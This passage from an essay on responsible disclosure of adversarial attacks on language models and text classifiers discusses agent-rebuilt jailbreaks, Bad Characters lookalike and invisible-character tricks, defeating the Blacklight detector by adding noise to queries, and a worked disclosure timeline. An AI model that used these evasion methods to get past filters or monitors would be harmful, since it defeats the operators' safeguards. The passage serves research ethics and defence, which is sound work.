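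Agents have also rebuilt published attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn 30 papers about attacks on language models' safety rules into working programs, in 28 minutes each on average. The success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, some higher and some lower. The agents could consult the official code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other eight. The averages combine both groups, so they don't show how much the missing code mattered.

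Withholding an attack's code can inconvenience researchers more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Attackers can often use an imperfect copy rebuilt from the paper. A spammer, for example, only needs messages to get through. Researchers who want to compare attacks, or test whether a defence stops one, need a faithful copy, because a defence that stops a badly rebuilt attack may fail against the original.

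Withholding the code for BinarySelect would achieve almost nothing, because a programmer could write the search from a paragraph of description, with or without a coding agent. SEP-Attack has more parts that a programmer could get wrong, such as the weighting of the four models and the choice of the ten texts to submit, so withholding its code might delay an attacker by days. That estimate assumes the attacker would bother to rebuild the attack. Someone who would run a finished program on impulse, but not spend an evening with a coding agent, may give up.

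A coding agent can't rebuild everything from a published description. Le and colleagues collected their 600,000 altered spellings from millions of real comments, and compiling a list of wordings that a particular filter accepts takes thousands of queries to that filter. GPT-2's method was public from the start, but two outsiders needed $50,000 to reproduce the trained model. As coding agents improve, researchers who want to keep careless people from using an attack will achieve more by withholding such data and models than by withholding the code.

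## What can a researcher do between full release and silence?

Besides withholding the code, a researcher can release a defence along with the attack, tell the affected operators first, share the code only on request or under a licence, or keep the whole attack private.

### Publishing everything

Full release lets other researchers check a result and test new defences against the original attack instead of a faulty copy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got past thirteen published defences, mostly for image classifiers. Before submitting the paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each defence and offered code or altered examples so that the team could check the results. Twelve teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth never replied. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code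 for all their attacks.

The defences were research proposals, so publication probably exposed few users. Advance notice mainly gave the people who knew each defence best a chance to find a mistake in the attack. Giving notice takes a few emails and hardly delays the paper, so anyone who attacks a published filter could do it.

Full release does nothing to prevent misuse. That matters little for a method like BinarySelect, which attackers could easily work out for themselves, but it matters a lot for a finished program that beats a particular service.

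### Adding a defence or a detector

If the paper includes a defence, operators can act as soon as they read it. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes the disclosure of Bad Characters, an attack that changes how a text is stored but not how it looks. For example, it can replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or insert invisible characters.

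Bad Characters suggests several remedies. One turns the text into a picture and reads it back with character recognition, so that the model receives only what a person would see. On a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters or hidden commands to reorder or delete letters, and most of those that used lookalike letters. It also lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%. Deleting the invisible characters takes less computation but doesn't help against lookalike letters.

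A published defence can also give false confidence. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences that had passed peer review at leading conferences. Nearly all had been tested against attacks designed to get round them, but many of those tests reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence, without adapting it properly. A defence described in the last two pages of an attack paper has probably had less testing than these thirteen, and an operator who installs it may stop looking for something better.

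Detectors have the same problem. Blacklight, a detector for image classifiers, raises an alarm when the fingerprints of recent queries are too alike. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed SEP-Attack, tested it against DPAttack, an image attack that uses only the classifier's output label. Blacklight caught two versions of DPAttack in 78% and 76.5% of cases. When the researchers added random noise to the queries, the detection rate fell to 0% for both. A researcher who publishes a detector for text attacks should therefore test it against an attacker who varies the queries on purpose.

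Developing and testing a defence can take months. If conferences required one, they would reject papers about weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to fix, and operators need to know about those too.

### Telling operators first

A researcher can notify the operator and wait for a repair before publishing, which reduces the risk that attackers will use the weakness first. This worked for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which recovered part of a commercial model from the service's answers and was published only after the affected companies had put protective measures in place. The researchers also sent advance copies to every company that might be affected, including those where they couldn't confirm that the attack worked.

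These companies could respond by changing what their services returned, without building a new model. The researchers also had good reason not to wait forever, because another group had independently found the same weakness.

Notification worked less well for Bad Characters. The researchers notified four suppliers of large language-processing systems before publication. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, only Google had acted by the time the researchers gave a talk about the work the following year, though they later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix.

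Some of the researchers had also found Trojan Source, a related trick that makes code look different to a human reviewer than to the computer. They reported it to nineteen suppliers of software development tools, and most of the affected teams took action, though some needed prodding. The same blog post suggests three possible reasons why machine-learning teams did less: data scientists may have a different attitude to security from programmers, large models take longer and cost more to rebuild, and the press is less interested in attacks on them.

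The cost of rebuilding a model can't fully explain why most suppliers hadn't acted, since a supplier can delete invisible characters before the text reaches the model. Bad Characters was an easy case because the suppliers were known and a partial remedy didn't require retraining, yet three of the four still hadn't acted when the researchers gave their talk. Four suppliers are too few to prove much, but a researcher who reports that a filter is sensitive to synonyms should probably expect even less action, because there is no such remedy for that weakness.

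Waiting delays other researchers as well as attackers, and a company that doesn't intend to fix anything can keep asking for more time. The researcher can limit the delay by giving the company a publication date in the first message. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days, which fits easily within the months that peer review usually takes.

Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services, run by Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, and began notifying the companies only after a conference had accepted the paper. With the tighter of two limits on how much an image could change, one version of the attack succeeded on 75 to 100% of the images, using about 20 queries on average. The best earlier method succeeded on 33 to 83% and needed 26 to 105 queries. Liu and colleagues considered coordinated disclosure "less applicable" because the attack exploits a general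 weakness of neural networks rather than a fault in one company's software. They also planned to send their analysis to the Blacklight team on publication.

Google can't repair the general weakness in 90 days, but researchers can notify a company without asking for a repair. With notice, each company could have searched its records for the test queries and checked whether its monitoring had detected them. Blacklight's developers could have looked for mistakes before publication, a chance that Tramèr and colleagues offered the developers of all thirteen defences.

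### When nobody owns the weakness

When many classifiers share a weakness, there is no single owner to notify. Suppose a researcher finds a way to choose synonyms that fool BERT-based classifiers with fewer queries. Google made BERT, an independent developer trained a copy to recognise abuse and put it online, a company built that copy into a moderation tool, and a forum rents the tool. The developer could add a warning to the download page, the company could hide the confidence scores, and the forum could limit how often people post. None of them can remove the weakness, and nobody has a list of all the other forums it affects.

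A fixed waiting period, such as 90 days, makes little sense here because the classifiers will be just as sensitive to synonyms when it ends.

Security researchers face a similar problem when a product's maker no longer exists. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a medical implant with a security flaw and a bankrupt manufacturer. Telling the patients respects their right to decide about their own bodies, but it may only frighten them, since nobody can repair the device. Forum owners, unlike these patients, can act on a warning by replacing the classifier or adding human review. But they need to hear about the problem first, and a published paper may be the only way to reach most of them.

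For models that anyone can download, Lent and colleagues recommend a reasonable effort to notify the owners. The researcher can post a notice on the site that hosts the model or write to its owners directly. Even this becomes laborious in a large study. A script can test an attack on 40 models overnight, but somebody then has to write to 40 owners and answer their questions.

### Where to send a report

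Researchers often don't know where to report a weakness in an AI system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve reporting channels and found that they differ in what they accept and how much they require from reporters. The table shows six of these channels.

| Channel | Whose systems it covers | What it accepts | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 |
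| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 |
| CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates disclosure | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities | 13 |
| AVID, a database of AI weaknesses | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 |

A vulnerability or hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, while an incident has already caused harm. A successful test attack on film reviews is not an incident, so it doesn't belong in a channel that takes only incidents. It may not count as a vulnerability under a company's rules either. Google's programme, for example, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts reports on three, and sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere.

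Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness probably affects both. A researcher who finds a wording trick that works on several companies' models therefore has to report it to each company separately.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to replace these with one. The reporter states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which is often illegal even to possess as evidence. The answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can send the result to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The system keeps no copy, because a central store of unrepaired weaknesses would attract attackers.

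Researchers can report almost anything this way, including a classifier's sensitivity to synonyms. When a report names a model, FLARE-AI adds the model's developer to the recipients. A report about BERT would therefore reach Google, but not the forum that rents a tool based on a copy. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the weaknesses that spread through retrained copies. They also haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

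### Withholding the usable parts

A researcher can explain how an attack works but leave out whatever makes it easy to use. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how language models' safety rules hold up over long conversations, describes the general strategies that succeeded against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as presenting a request as academic work. It leaves out the exact prompts, because someone could copy them without learning anything. Other researchers can ask the author for them.

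The author didn't notify the three companies, on the grounds that the strategies were already well known. But the author also considered the exact prompts dangerous enough to withhold. Sending them to the companies privately would have let the companies test their next models without giving attackers anything.

A researcher who publishes an attack on text classifiers can withhold the list of altered messages that a live filter accepts. Other researchers rarely need that list to understand the method, but without it they can't check whether the messages still made sense to a reader. The researcher can partly make up for this by showing the messages to a few independent judges and publishing their verdicts.

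Sharing on request relies on authors, who may change jobs and stop answering their old email. They also have to decide whom to trust. A university address is easy to check, but a volunteer who runs a forum's spam filter doesn't have one, and a student who has one may pass the files on. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, warn that restricted access can also keep out people with legitimate uses. Handling requests may be worthwhile for a large collection of wordings, but hardly for a small saving in queries.

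### What can a licence enforce?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use DPAttack to get past content filters. They argue that exposing the weakness of current defences is worth this risk, and they plan to reduce it by releasing the code under a "responsible usage license". They have put the code, data and model weights in a public repository.

A licence tells people what the authors allow them to do with the code. If a company broke the licence by selling the attack to spammers, the authors could threaten to sue, or ask the site hosting the company's copy to remove it. But they would first have to discover the misuse and identify who was responsible, and university researchers seldom have the time or money for that. Someone who posts spam from false accounts has no reason to worry about the licence.

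A licence also doesn't cover the idea, because copyright protects only the program as written. Anyone can read the paper and write their own program, or have a coding agent write it.

A licence that restricts how the code is used may deter legitimate users rather than attackers. A firm's lawyers might refuse to let engineers test a filter with code whose permitted uses are vague, while a spammer will ignore the terms. If authors want a licence, it should clearly allow testing one's own systems and testing others' with permission. Honest users can then see what the authors intended, but the authors shouldn't count the licence as protection when they weigh the risk of publishing.

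### Keeping the attack private

Researchers can also decide not to publish an attack, or not to develop it at all. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 22.7% of participants said they limited misuse by choosing tasks they thought were unlikely to cause harm, while 31.8% took no steps to limit it. The survey had only 48 participants, so these figures are rough.

Kaffee and colleagues also summarise an older argument against legal bans on dangerous research. One country can't stop work in another, lawmakers can't describe a fast-moving field precisely, and nobody knows in advance which results will be harmful. Only the third objection applies to a researcher deciding whether to keep one attack private. They may withhold a harmless method, or publish one that turns out to be useful to attackers.

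If a researcher stays silent and somebody else finds the attack, operators will have lost time they could have used to prepare. Silence also leaves other researchers to repeat the work. Silence therefore suits few attacks. One example is a finished program that beats a single service by exploiting its general sensitivity to wording. Even then, the researcher can send the service the details and publish only the finding that its type of filter is weak.

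### What the rules ask

Professional rules leave most of this to the researcher. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has adopted the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics. Kaffee and colleagues point out that, under the code, computing professionals should consider whether people will use their work in socially responsible ways, but researchers get little guidance on how to judge that. Under the code, they also should not enter other people's systems unless they reasonably believe they have permission or have a compelling public-interest reason.

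Authors who submit papers to ACL conferences also fill in the Responsible NLP checklist. They state whether they discuss the potential risks of their work and the terms of use for anything they release, but not whether they notified anyone. An author can truthfully tick the box about risks after writing half a sentence on misuse, as Belde and colleagues did for Hybrid Select.

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, requires authors to consider everyone their research could affect. The ethics section on DPAttack therefore deals separately with the commercial services, Blacklight's developers, the people shown in the test images, and society. This separation makes the reasoning easier to criticise, because readers can see when the researchers planned to contact each company and why.

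The conference also has an open-science policy, under which authors normally release their code and data or explain why they can't, so withholding part of an attack requires a justification. Releasing everything is a sensible default for tests on public models, but the policy shouldn't lead anyone to release a list of messages that a live filter accepts.

Neither set of rules has much effect once a paper is public. Many researchers post a preprint before any reviewer has seen it, so they should decide what to disclose before they post.

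### Is it legal to test a live service?

Researchers who run a classifier on their own computer rarely need anyone's permission, but Lent and colleagues explain that security researchers are expected to get consent before testing a system on somebody else's servers. Liu and colleagues admit that they may have broken the terms of use of the services they tested. They used properly registered accounts, paid the fees and kept the number of queries low. They considered the possible breach necessary to learn how real services perform.

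In the United States, such work has weak legal protection. In 2022, the Department of Justice updated its guidelines to say that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Lent and colleagues point out that this is a policy, not a law, so some of this research may still be illegal even though nobody will prosecute it. A later administration can change the policy. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing the researcher or closing their account, and it doesn't apply in other countries.

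Researchers who tell the company first can still be sued. In 2013, Volkswagen sued university researchers who had reported a weakness in its remote car keys before publishing it.

A company can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules. If a mail provider's rules cover software flaws but exclude spam, a researcher who sends reworded spam to test the filter may have no protection. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described safe harbours for good-faith researchers as essential, and noted that a better reporting system doesn't settle who is liable. Anonymous reporting would help people who fear a lawsuit, but only three of the twelve reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues compared allow it.

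The safest course is to get written permission that names the accounts, the dates and the maximum number of queries. Without it, a researcher should at least read the provider's terms, ask the university's ethics board and lawyers, and send test messages only to their own accounts.

### A worked decision

A hypothetical paper presents a new way to choose which words to change. On public models, the method reduces the average number of queries per text by 20%, from 400 to 320. The success rate falls from 50% to 48%, so the average number of queries per success falls by 17%, from 800 to 667.

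The researchers also tried the method on one commercial mail filter, sending 50 spam messages to their own accounts. Twelve got through without any changes, and the attack got eight of the other 38 through. The attack was possible because the filter's rejection notices included a number that rose with the filter's confidence that a message was spam. The researchers hadn't asked the provider for permission.

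They have found two things that call for different treatment. The number in the notices is a leak at one company, which can remove it. The filter's sensitivity to wording is a general weakness with no repair. The researchers should stop testing, inform their ethics board and take legal advice. They can then follow this timetable:

| When | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Report the leak to the provider, with the dates, the accounts, the eight messages and a publication date 90 days away |
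| Day 15 | Ask CERT/CC for help if the provider hasn't replied |
| Before day 90 | Submit the paper for review without the provider's name or the location of the leak, and post no preprint |
| Day 90 | Publish, or allow one extra month if the provider can show that a repair is under way |

Waiting does researchers little harm, because a 20% saving in queries on film reviews isn't urgent news and peer reviewers need the time anyway. When the paper comes out, the researchers can post a short notice on the pages that host the public models. They have no reason to post it earlier, since the models' owners have nothing to repair.

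The paper should include the full method and the code for the public models, because a competent programmer could rebuild the search from the description and other researchers need the original for comparisons. It should report both the 20% and the 17%, so that readers can see what researchers and attackers each save. It should also say that 12 of the 50 spam messages arrived without any attack, because otherwise the eight successes look more impressive than they are.

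The researchers should leave out the eight messages and the program that sent mail and read the notices. Readers don't need them to understand the method, and both would help somebody attack this provider. If the provider has removed the leak, the paper can name the provider and explain exactly where the confidence score appeared, so that other companies can check their own notices. If the leak is still open, the paper should say only that some filters include a confidence score in their rejection notices. That is enough for an operator to check its own system, though an attacker could also look for the leak.

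Without the leak, there would be little reason to wait 90 days. The researchers could send the provider the eight messages, give it two weeks to point out mistakes, and then publish the result without naming the provider.
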